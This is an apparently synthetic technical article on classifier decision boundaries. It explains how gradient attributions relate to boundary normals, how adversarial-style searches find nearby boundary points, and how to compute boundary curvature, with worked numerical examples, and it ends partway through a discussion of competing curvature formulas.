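# Decision boundary geometry and the reliability of gradient-based feature attributions

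## Decision boundaries, gradients and attributions

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers called features (for a photograph, the brightness values of its pixels), so every possible input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the surfaces where regions of different classes meet are its decision boundaries. With two features, a boundary is a curve that can be drawn on a page, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, so the boundaries between classes of such pictures cannot be drawn.

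People who rely on a classifier often want to know which features a decision depended on. A common tool is gradient attribution, which scores each feature using the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input. Derivatives also determine which direction a decision boundary faces, so the boundary's geometry is relevant to how much an attribution should be trusted.

### Scores, ties and normals

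A neural network classifier computes one number for each class, the class's logit, and predicts the class with the largest. A function called softmax turns the logits f_1, f_2 and so on into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

Softmax preserves the order of the class scores, so it does not change the prediction. For two classes i and j, the score difference is F = f_i − f_j, which is positive where class i outscores class j. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between the two classes as the set of inputs where F = 0. Swapping i and j flips the sign of F but does not change this set. With three or more classes, a third class may outscore both i and j where they tie, and crossing F = 0 there does not change the prediction. The actual decision boundary is therefore the part of F = 0 where i and j tie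 for the highest score.

All inputs that share one value of an output form a level surface of that output, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The decision boundary lies on the zero level surface of F. The gradient ∇F, the list of F's partial derivatives, is perpendicular to the level surface through any point where it exists and is not zero. F is constant on the surface, so its slope in any direction along the surface is zero. That slope equals the dot product of ∇F with the direction, and a zero dot product means the two are perpendicular. Dividing the gradient by its length gives the boundary normal, n = ∇F / ‖∇F‖.

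A linear classifier with two features shows all of this in numbers. Let the logits be

f_1 = 2x1 + 5x2 − 5

f_2 = −x1 + x2

so that F = 3x1 + 4x2 − 5. The boundary is a straight line. The gradient is (3, 4) at every input, its length is 5, and the normal is (0.6, 0.8). At the input (3, 4) the score difference is 20. Each unit of movement straight towards the line lowers F by 5, so the boundary distance is 4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), where F is indeed zero. Any other input would have given the same normal.

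### Three gradient attributions

Write S for whichever output of the model someone wants to explain. The saliency map is the plain gradient:

saliency(x) = ∇S(x)

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, argued from the linear case, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. Near any given image, a network's score is approximately such a sum, with the gradient as its weights. A saliency map therefore shows which features of that image would change the score most if each changed by the same tiny amount.

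A tiny change can be the wrong thing to ask about. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole rise. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

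IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt

For the flat function with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the rest, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full rise in output. In general, the attributions divide up the difference in output between the input and the baseline, so they add up to S(x) − S(b). This property is called completeness.

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

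SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇S(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution of spread σ

Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for one pixel along a short path between two images that look identical. The derivatives varied widely, although the predicted class never changed. Averaging the derivatives over noisy copies of an input gives the typical sensitivity in its neighbourhood, and the noise level σ sets the size of that neighbourhood. They judged the resulting maps by eye because they had no ground truth.

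On a linear classifier the methods nearly coincide. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) point out in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that the saliency map, SmoothGrad and the integral inside Integrated Gradients then all give the direction of the boundary normal. Integrated Gradients can still give a different direction, because it multiplies the integral by the input minus the baseline. Take S = F in the example above, with baseline (0, 0). The input (3, 4) gets the attributions (9, 16), which sum to 25, the rise of F from −5 to 20. The input (10, 1) gets (30, 4), so feature 1 has most of the attribution even though feature 2 has the larger weight everywhere. Both results are correct, since the attributions measure each feature's share of the change in score rather than the direction of the boundary.

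When a model is nonlinear, researchers disagree about whether attributions should describe local or long-range effects. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, consider differentiable classifiers with continuous features. They prove that any attribution whose signs correctly give the local effect of each feature must have the same signs as the gradient. They also show why this requirement can't be extended beyond local effects. In one of their examples, the class probability is the logistic function of x², which falls from 0.56 at x = −0.5 to 0.5 at x = 0 and then rises to 0.73 at x = 1, so no single sign describes the effect of increasing x from −0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that among methods that add up gradients along one path, only Integrated Gradients always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points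 out that each such uniqueness proof applies only within a family of methods chosen in advance.

### Which output to differentiate

None of these formulas specifies S. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) note in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that a single logit is the more common choice, though they use the log-probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for generating images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. But those other scores matter as much as the class's own when explaining a decision. In the linear example, the gradient of f_1 is (2, 5), about 15 degrees from the boundary normal. It is perpendicular to the level lines of f_1, which cross the boundary at an angle.

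A deeper problem is that a logit's gradient can change while the model's decisions stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* by adding the same function g(x) to every logit, where g can be any differentiable function. This changes each logit's gradient by ∇g but leaves the score differences, probabilities, predictions and training loss unchanged. With g = 10x1, the gradient of f_1 in the example becomes (12, 5), which reverses the ranking of the two features. With g = −2x1 − 5x2, f_1 equals −5 at every input, so its gradient is zero and its saliency map is blank. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that single logit gradients are "meaningless on their own".

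That proof shows what can happen, not that ordinary training produces large arbitrary shifts. Saliency maps taken from logits often do look sensible, which puzzled Srinivas and Fleuret. They hypothesize that logits also carry information about how the data are distributed, and in their experiments, strengthening that link during training improved the gradient maps. The offset can still cause trouble in practice. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that the raw logit of the target word in GPT-2, an early language model, is around −100. If the attributions have to add up to the output, they then mostly divide up that offset. The paper's remedy is to subtract the average logit or use a logit difference.

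Probabilities are immune to the shift, as Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive. The reason is plain if one writes their gradients as sums of score differences:

∇ log p_i = Σ_{k≠i} p_k ∇(f_i − f_k)

∇p_i = p_i ∇ log p_i

With two classes this gives ∇ log p_1 = (1 − p_1) ∇F. At any one input, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the score difference point in the same direction and differ only in length. At (3, 4) in the linear example, 1 − p_1 is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the log-probability gradient has length about 10⁻⁸, while ∇F has length 5. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) works through the same algebra to trace a language model's answers to its training documents, and there the gradient also shrinks as confidence approaches 1.

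With more than two classes, the log-probability gradient is a sum of the contrasts with every rival class, each weighted by that rival's probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding formula for Grad-CAM, a method that builds its map from gradients at an inner layer of the network. Near the boundary between i and j, those two classes usually share almost all the probability, so the sum is nearly a multiple of ∇F. Elsewhere it may not be. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?", and the output to differentiate depends on which question someone is asking.

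| Output | Question it suits | Does a shared shift of the logits change its gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit f_i | What raises the raw score of class i? | Yes |
| Score difference f_i − f_j | Why i rather than j, and which way does their boundary face? | No |
| Log-probability log p_i | What favours class i over all its rivals together? | No, but the gradient fades as p_i nears 1 |

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated an experiment on nine trained image classifiers that nudged every pixel of the input photographs slightly in the direction of an attribution. Following the logit gradient raised the logit, while following the gradient of the score difference with the strongest rival class raised both the probability of the correct class and the accuracy.

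Benchmarks of finished attribution maps give conflicting results on whether to explain probabilities or logits. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a variant of Integrated Gradients and found that switching from probabilities to logits worsened the score in all nine settings. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse for methods of this kind. Averaging along a path complicates the comparison because, with two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) ∇F, and the factor p(1 − p) gives the most weight to points where p is near one half and the model is unsure. The benchmarks therefore do not show which output is better, and an attribution is incomplete unless its output is named. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) requires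 every attribution for a language model to state which score it explains.

### Flat pieces and kinks

Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes how these networks divide the input space into tiles with flat sides. On each tile, every logit is a linear function plus a constant, as in the worked example. Each logit is continuous where tiles meet, but its slope can jump there, and the points where it does are the kinks. *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) defines kinks as the points that have no neighbourhood, however small, on which the function is linear plus a constant.

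*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives a small example of this. Three first-layer neurons divide a plane into seven regions with three straight lines. A second-layer neuron adds a line that passes through six of those regions and bends wherever it crosses one of the first three lines, which brings the total to 13 regions.

*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves that the decision boundary, the set F = 0, also consists of finitely many flat pieces. Within one tile, the distance to the plane of such a piece is |F| divided by the length of the gradient, as in the linear example, where it was 20 / 5. But the gradient at an input describes only that input's tile. Wang and colleagues note that if the nearest boundary piece lies in another tile, the gradient may be perpendicular only to an imaginary extension of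 some piece. Second derivatives are zero inside every tile, so all bending occurs at the kinks, which complicates any measurement of curvature.

### Good fit, poor fit and adversarial training

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a measure of error on labelled examples. Balestriero and colleagues require the trained network to fit the training data and to generalise, meaning that it also gives right answers on data from outside the training set. A model overfits if it fits the training data but does not generalise, and underfits if it fails to fit even the training data, as when a straight boundary has to separate classes that only a curve could separate.

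A standard model trains on unmodified data. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches within a fixed distance of each training input for a change that raises the loss, and the model then trains on the changed input with the original label. This is meant to keep the model's predictions from changing when an input is altered slightly in ways chosen to cause errors.

One invented classifier is useful for seeing what overfitting does to a gradient. Suppose an input truly belongs to class 1 when x2 is above zero and to class 2 when it is below, so that the true boundary is the line x2 = 0 and x1 is irrelevant. A model has instead learned

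F = x2 − 0.1 sin(20 x1)

Its boundary is a wave that reaches 0.1 to either side of the true line, with crests about 0.31 apart. A boundary like this could arise by bending around a few wrongly labelled training points near the line. If inputs are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1 in both features, the model misclassifies only about 3 percent of them.

The model's gradient is (−2 cos(20 x1), 1). At a crest, such as x1 = π/40, the gradient is (0, 1) and agrees with the true normal. At x1 = 0 it is (−2, 1), which is 63 degrees off. A saliency map there gives x1 twice the weight of x2, although only x2 matters in the rule the model should have learned. The map is a poor guide to that rule even though it is the model's exact derivative. The gradient does not depend on x2, so the same is true at the input (0, 1), which is ten wave heights above the true line and which the model classifies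 correctly.

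## Finding the boundary near an input

To measure a decision boundary near an input, one first has to find a point on the boundary. The nearest point is usually the most useful, because it gives both the distance to the boundary and the boundary's normal at that point.

### The minimum-distance problem

Let x be an input that the model assigns to class i, and let δ be a change to it. The task is to minimise ‖δ‖ subject to two conditions:

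max_{j≠i} f_j(x + δ) ≥ f_i(x + δ)

0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 in every feature

The first condition requires some other class to score at least as high as class i, and that class is j in the score difference F. The second keeps every pixel within its valid range. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) includes this second condition in its problem statement, and its importance can be easy to underestimate.

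The distance from an input to the boundary depends on how one measures length. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, while the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. Distances in different norms are not comparable, so a boundary distance should be reported with its norm.

The formula from the linear case, |F| divided by the length of the gradient, is not a reliable substitute for a search. In the wavy example, F = x2 − 0.1 sin(20 x1), the input (0, 1) has F = 1 and a gradient of length 2.24, so the formula gives a distance of 0.45. The nearest boundary point is about (0.076, 0.100), just beside a crest, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.903. Walking in a straight line against the gradient also works poorly here. That line first meets the boundary after 2.13 units, at x1 = 1.91, outside the square that the inputs come from.

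*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar problem in trained networks. The formula gave distances that were much too small unless the input was within about 0.01 of the boundary, and the gradient could point well away from the closest boundary point. Moving the input along the gradient until its predicted class changed gave a much better estimate than the formula.

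### Why exact answers are rare

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether any input within a given distance of x gets a different class is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

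The proof starts from 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a logical formula built from three-part clauses. ReLU networks can compute such formulas, so one can build a network whose class changes near x exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding class changes would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), which repaired an earlier hardness proof for a related problem, shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. These are worst-case results about specially built networks, and the problem may be easier for a particular trained network.

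In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used an exact solver called Reluplex, which either proves that no input within a given radius changes class or returns one that does. They repeatedly tested a radius between the largest one proved safe and the distance to the closest class change found so far, until the gap was below 0.001. Their network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and classified small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Even so, the solver finished only 38 of 90 searches on the standard model in the ℓ∞ norm.

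Solvers have improved since then, but in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a substantial number of queries still exceeded the one-hour limit. The timeouts clustered around the radius at which the answer changes from "no class change" to "class change", which is the distance to the boundary.

Practical measurements rely on searches that may miss the nearest boundary point. A successful search finds an input with a different class, and the distance to that input is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A failed search gives no bound. A proof that no class change exists within some radius gives a lower bound, and Marro and Lombardi note that the two kinds of method can work together.

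On small networks, we can measure how loose the upper bound is. Carlini and colleagues found that the distances from a strong gradient search were, on average, about 12 percent above the proved minimum in the ℓ∞ norm. In many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 percent lower than the search result, because gradient descent stops at a local minimum. Taking small random steps before searching did not help much. The wavy example also has local minima. Near the next crest to the left, there is a boundary point 0.930 from (0, 1), and moving a little way along the boundary in either direction increases the distance.

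Marro and Lombardi got closer by running seven methods on each image and keeping the nearest result. On roughly 2,200 images from each of two datasets, this overstated the exact ℓ∞ distance by an average of 4.1 percent on MNIST and 2.2 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The errors were regular enough that a linear correction fitted them well. But the networks had at most about 80,000 weights, and the comparison left out the 12 to 16 percent of examples for which the solver could not prove a minimum. Image classifiers in ordinary use have millions of weights, and exact distances are generally unavailable for them, so nobody knows whether the error stays this small.

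### The usual search procedure

The search methods come from security research, where people call them attacks because they produce inputs that fool a model. Here they serve only as measuring tools. Cinà and colleagues divide them into two families. A fixed-budget search looks for the change that raises the loss most within a chosen radius. The best known is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back inside the radius whenever it strays out. A minimum-norm search tries to make the change itself as short as possible. The Carlini–Wagner method, for example, minimises

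‖δ‖ + c × max(f_i(x + δ) − max_{j≠i} f_j(x + δ), 0)

The second term penalises changes that leave class i with the highest score, and it is zero once another class scores at least as high. The constant c sets the weight of this penalty relative to the length of the change.

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Run several different searches, including at least one that minimises length directly.
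2. Keep the closest class-changing input that any of them visited.
3. Bisect the line from x to that input to find where the class changes.
4. Compare the direction of the line with the boundary normal at the point found.
5. Count the inputs for which every search failed, and report them separately.

The first two steps guard against a weak search. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 methods and found that different implementations of the same method could give significantly different results. Many implementations returned the last point they reached rather than the best one. The exact minimum distances weren't available, so they estimated the minimum for each input as the smallest distance that any method found.

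Wang and colleagues, who built attributions from boundary points, found much closer points on CIFAR-10 when they added a second search method. For a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, PGD alone found boundary points at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.412 from the input. Adding the Carlini–Wagner method reduced the average to 0.120, and adding a third method did not change it. Part of the gap probably came from the choice of radii. The smallest radius they gave PGD was 0.2, which is larger than the final average distance, and PGD isn't designed to minimize distance within its radius. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, adding the second method barely changed the average for a standard model (0.549 to 0.548), so a search's performance on one dataset is a poor guide to its performance on another.

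Bisection removes that kind of overshoot. The class at x differs from the class at the point found, so the line between them crosses a boundary. Testing the midpoint shows which half contains a crossing, and ten repetitions shrink the interval containing it by a factor of 1,024. If the line crosses several boundaries, bisection may settle on a later one, but the result is still an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary.

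The fourth step is needed because bisection does not improve the direction. In the ℓ2 norm, the line from x to the nearest boundary point must be parallel to the normal there if the boundary is smooth at that point and no pixel is at the edge of its range. If it were not parallel, moving the point along the boundary would shorten the line.

In the wavy example, a search starts at (0, 1) and repeatedly jumps to where the local gradient predicts F will be zero. It moves to (0.40, 0.80), then (0.21, 0.15), then (0.09, 0.02), which is across the boundary and 0.983 from the start. Bisection reduces the distance to 0.904, very near the true 0.903. The normal at that point is still 17 degrees away from the line between the start and the point, so a slightly closer point exists. The local minimum at distance 0.930 also passes this angle check, so passing it doesn't prove that the search has found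 the closest point.

Failed searches need to be counted separately because software may hide them. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments on a standard model, the combined search succeeded for 72.1 percent of images. When every method failed, their code returned the first method's last point, which was still inside the original class, so a normal computed there would not describe the boundary.

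### Searching in many directions

A single nearest point gives little information about the rest of the boundary around an input. For each image, Paiton and colleagues extended the search to many directions at once, using the following steps.

They first searched for a short change δ_1 that made the model misclassify the image. The search minimised 1/L + κ‖δ‖, where L is the loss for the correct class, while keeping all pixels within range. They chose the weight κ by binary search. They then repeated the search, requiring the new change δ_2 to be perpendicular to δ_1. The third change had to be perpendicular to the first two, and so on, up to 50 changes. Without this condition, each search could return nearly the same point. The procedure is greedy, fixing each direction before searching for the next, so every length is again an upper bound.

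These perpendicular directions span a flat slice of the input space, centred on the image, with one dimension per direction. To see where the boundary lies between them, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the slice and used bisection to find the boundary along each. Each random direction was a sum of the perpendicular ones with normally distributed weights, which spreads the sample evenly over all angles.

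They applied this to 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, which all the networks classified correctly. The networks were ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each in a standard version and a version adversarially trained with changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.5. The table gives the percentage accuracy that remained for the two ResNet-50 networks after changes of a given ℓ2 length along the first and the tenth direction.

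| ℓ2 length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25 | 95.25 | 90.83 | 90.83 |
| 0.1 | 51.43 | 83.82 | 86.29 | 90.83 |
| 0.25 | 1.91 | 10.48 | 79.93 | 90.83 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 65.40 | 87.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36.33 | 73.57 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.72 | 17.26 |

Each figure equals the network's ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images whose boundary was farther away than the stated length. For example, 51.43 percent is 95.25 times 0.54, so 46 images had a boundary within 0.1. In the standard network, only two images had no boundary within 0.25. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, would alter each value by about one brightness level out of 255. The results also support the lower of the two averages from Wang and colleagues, because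 an average distance of 0.412 is hard to reconcile with 98 of the 100 images having a boundary within 0.25.

Even along the tenth direction, the standard network had a boundary within 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images. If the boundary were a single flat surface and the first search were exact, the first direction would be normal to the boundary, and no direction perpendicular to the first would reach it. The short distances along later directions must therefore come from a boundary that bends, from boundaries with other classes, or from errors in the first search.

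Such errors could matter a good deal, because the number of short perpendicular directions is more sensitive to search quality than the first distance is. If the boundary is flat and at distance d, a first direction 30 degrees off the normal reaches it at 1.15d, and a direction perpendicular to that one can then reach it at 2d. An overshoot of 15 percent is well within the range Carlini and colleagues saw on small networks.

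Between the perpendicular directions, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions, with most of the increase in the first few dimensions. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary stays close to an image throughout a large, continuous part of the input space. They take this as evidence against earlier suggestions that class changes near an image occur only in isolated pockets or at sharp spikes of the boundary.

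The conclusion is well supported for the slices they examined, but these had at most 50 of the 3,072 dimensions, and the search selected them for having a nearby boundary. The boundary may not be equally close in a random direction of the full space. The sampling within each slice was adequate for averages. When they repeated it with ten random seeds for one image, the mean distance was 0.0933 and varied by less than 1 percent. But a sample of 100 directions in 50 dimensions could miss a narrow region where the boundary is much nearer or farther.

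Training affected the distances more than architecture did. The two standard networks had similar distances, while the adversarially trained WideResNet-70 had somewhat larger distances than the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The class on the other side of the boundary also varied with direction, so computing F at these points requires taking j from each boundary point separately. Adversarial training of the ResNet-50 made the mix of neighbouring classes more varied for eight of the ten original classes.

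### The edge of the valid range

A search can easily propose pixel values below 0 or above 1. A common fix is clipping, which replaces these with the nearest valid value. Clipping is harmless if one only wants a valid input that changes the class, provided one rechecks the class afterwards. But it changes the direction of δ, which breaks methods that depend on angles.

For a two-pixel picture x = (0.9, 0.5), the changes (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2) are perpendicular, and both push the first pixel to 1.1. Clipping that pixel to 1 turns the changes into (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, −0.2), which are 127 degrees apart instead of 90.

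Paiton and colleagues used 100 MNIST images to check how clipping affects two earlier methods. *The space of transferable adversarial examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) used perpendicular directions to estimate how many dimensions of class-changing inputs surround an image. *Decision boundary analysis of adversarial examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) measured boundary distances along a set of directions meant to cover the whole input space. After clipping, no pair of directions in either method was still perpendicular, so a count of dimensions based on them is unreliable. Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by constraining their search to the valid pixel range.

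That condition does not help when the boundary in a given direction lies outside the valid range. This happens often on MNIST because its pixels are mostly close to pure black or pure white, so many have almost no room to move one way. For the standard network, about 90 percent of the random directions in six-dimensional slices around MNIST images met the boundary only outside the range. The search for perpendicular directions also stopped early on MNIST. It found fewer than 30 for over 95 percent of the images, compared with 50 for every CIFAR-10 image.

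The problem was smaller on CIFAR-10 but still present. Paiton and colleagues reported distances only for boundary points within the range, which they found in at least 40 percent of the sampled directions for the standard network and 60 percent for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is probably farther away in the missing directions, so the averages are likely too low. It would be safer to report the share of directions with no valid boundary point alongside the average for the rest.

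### Large gradients do not mark the boundary

Searching takes a lot of computation. Looking for places where the model's output changes fastest takes less, but the gradient is not always longest at the boundary, even though the prediction switches there. In the wavy example, the gradient has length 2.24 at (0, 1), far from the boundary, but only 1 at a crest, which is on the boundary.

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, work out when the idea holds. They measure sensitivity, the largest possible ratio of the change in a chosen output to the very small input change that causes it. When the output is a single number, this is the length of the gradient. Their main results assume that each class's inputs follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, that the classes are equally common, and that training finds the best possible model.

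With two classes, let r be the signed distance from the boundary and let α measure how well separated the classes are. The probability p of one class changes with r at a rate of α p(1 − p), which is largest on the boundary. But if the model is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the difference between the class scores is αr. Its gradient has length α everywhere, so a map of gradient lengths would not show the boundary. Training the raw score with squared error instead gives the same boundary, but the gradient of that score peaks there. The location of a peak therefore depends on the training loss and on which output one differentiates, even when the decisions are identical.

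With three classes, even the probabilities can be misleading. If two classes tie at probability a, the third has probability 1 − 2a. Panahi and colleagues place the class centres at the corners of an equilateral triangle and prove that sensitivity has a local minimum across the boundary when a is between 1/3 and about 0.379, close to where all three classes meet. Farther along the boundary, where a is larger, sensitivity has a local maximum. A small network trained on 21,000 samples showed the predicted minimum at a = 0.35 and the predicted maximum at a = 0.40. In both cases the most sensitive direction was still the boundary normal, so this direction can be correct even when the size of the sensitivity is misleading.

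Hidden layers are even less reliable, because they may respond to features that the final decision ignores. In one constructed example, the boundary is at x1 = 0, but a hidden layer has a sensitivity of 1.01 there and 2.04 at x1 = 1. The larger value comes from a part of the layer that has no effect on the output.

These counterexamples rule out any general rule that sensitivity peaks at the boundary. They do not show how often the rule fails in large image classifiers, and several earlier experiments found high sensitivity near boundaries. A peak can suggest where to start a search, but only a change in the predicted class confirms that the search has crossed a boundary.

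## Measuring how curved the boundary is

The normal at a boundary point defines a flat surface that touches the boundary there. Curvature measures how quickly the boundary bends away from that surface, so it limits how far from the point the normal still describes the boundary's orientation well.

### Curvature from the turning of the normal

A boundary is curved where its normal turns as one moves along it. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) gives the standard definition of curvature, which measures this turning with the shape operator. The operator takes a direction along the surface and returns the negative of the rate at which the unit normal changes in that direction. Along certain directions, called the principal directions, the operator only stretches or flips its input, and the stretching factors are the principal curvatures.

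To compute this from the score difference F, let v be a unit vector that points along the boundary (a tangent direction) and let H be the input Hessian of F. As the input moves along v, the gradient of F changes at the rate Hv. The part of this change that lies along the normal n only makes the gradient longer or shorter. The rest turns it. Removing the first part and dividing by the gradient's length gives the turning rate:

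change of n along v = P H v / ‖∇F‖, with P = I − n nᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and P removes whatever part of a vector lies along n. Apart from its sign, the full table of curvatures is therefore the matrix

A = P H P / ‖∇F‖

and the curvature along one tangent direction is

κ(v) = vᵀ H v / ‖∇F‖

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) applies the second formula to neural networks. The formula gives κ(v), the curvature of the curve where the boundary meets the plane containing v and the normal. The absolute value of κ(v) is one over the radius of the circle that best fits this curve. The plane has to contain the normal because a slanted slice exaggerates the bending. For example, a plane that cuts a sphere of radius 1 at a distance of 0.8 from its centre produces a circle of radius only 0.6.

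A sphere makes a good test case because its curvature is known. If F = x·x, the level surface F = r² is a sphere of radius r. On this sphere the gradient 2x has length 2r and the Hessian is 2I, so the curvature in every tangent direction is 2 / (2r) = 1/r. With D features, the surface has D − 1 perpendicular tangent directions and therefore D − 1 principal curvatures, all equal to 1/r.

In the wavy example, F = x2 − 0.1 sin(20 x1), the only nonzero second derivative is 40 sin(20 x1), taken with respect to x1 twice. At a crest, the gradient is (0, 1), the tangent direction is (1, 0) and the curvature is 40. The best-fitting circle there has a radius of 0.025, and moving 0.01 sideways turns the normal by about 22 degrees. Halfway up the wave, at (π/120, 0.05), the second derivative is 20, the gradient has length 2 and the tangent direction is (0.5, 0.87), so the curvature is 20 × 0.25 / 2 =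 2.5.

Curvature has units of one over distance. Storing pixels as numbers from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes the measured curvature 255 times smaller, so a reported curvature can't be interpreted without the input scale.

### The Hessian alone does not give the curvature

Without the projection and the division, a large Hessian does not imply a curved boundary. For example, if F = h(w·x), where w is a fixed vector and h is a smooth function of one number, the gradient is h′(w·x) w and the Hessian is h″(w·x) w wᵀ. Any tangent direction v is perpendicular to w, so vᵀHv is zero and the boundary is flat, however large h″ is. If w has length 1 and h(t) = exp(10t) − 1, the Hessian on the boundary has an eigenvalue of 100, which only describes how the slope of F changes as one crosses the boundary.

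A sharply curved boundary can also have a small Hessian. Multiplying the wavy example by 0.001 shrinks its largest second derivative to 0.04 but leaves the boundary unchanged, with a curvature of 40 at its crests. More generally, multiplying F by any smooth positive function changes the Hessian but not the boundary, and the projection and division in the curvature formula cancel the change exactly.

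Paiton and colleagues note that some earlier work used the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, which has the same problem. For two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−F)). In the linear example, where the gradient of F is (3, 4) everywhere, the Hessian of this loss has an eigenvalue of 6.25 at the boundary, even though the boundary is straight. The loss Hessian may still help in studying how gradients change near an input, but it does not measure the shape of the boundary.

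ReLU networks bend only at their kinks, so the formula returns zero everywhere else, even for a boundary that bends a lot. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks with ELU, an activation function whose slope does not jump. The alternative is to compare gradients at two points a short distance apart, but the result then depends on the distance.

### Which way the boundary bends

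Swapping the two classes reverses the sign of F and H, and therefore the sign of the curvature. Paiton and colleagues fix the sign by taking i to be the class of the input, so that F is positive on the input's side. The formula then needs a minus sign:

κ(v) = −vᵀ H v / ‖∇F‖

With this convention, curvature is positive where the boundary curves around the input and negative where it curves away. For an input at the centre of a sphere, with its own class inside, F is r² − x·x and the curvature is +1/r. If F is positive on the far side instead, as in the sphere calculation above, the same rule holds without the minus sign. For the input (0, 1) in the wavy example, the crests bulge towards the input and have curvature −40, while the troughs have curvature +40. For an input below the boundary, the signs would be reversed.

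The sign matters because the nearest boundary point cannot have just any positive curvature. Suppose this point is at distance d from the input. A small step of length s along the boundary moves sideways by about s, and the curvature moves it towards the input by about κs²/2. The new squared distance is

s² + (d − κs²/2)² ≈ d² + (1 − κd) s²

If κ were greater than 1/d, the new point would be closer than the supposedly nearest one. Every principal curvature at the nearest point is therefore at most 1/d, so any positive bend has a radius of curvature of at least d, while negative curvature has no such limit.

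The curvature limit gives a second check on a search result, in addition to comparing the search direction with the normal. For example, the input (−π/40, 1) is directly above a trough. The line straight down meets the boundary at distance 1.1 and is parallel to the normal there, so the angle check passes. But the curvature at that point is +40, far above the limit of 1/1.1 = 0.91, so the bottom of the trough is not even a local minimum of the distance. Moving along the boundary in either direction leads to a closer point.

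### A dispute over the formula

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong. One of these is the matrix A, which Poole, Lahiri and colleagues used to study networks with random weights in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). Another, from Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, has the same form as A but builds P from the gradient instead of the unit normal.

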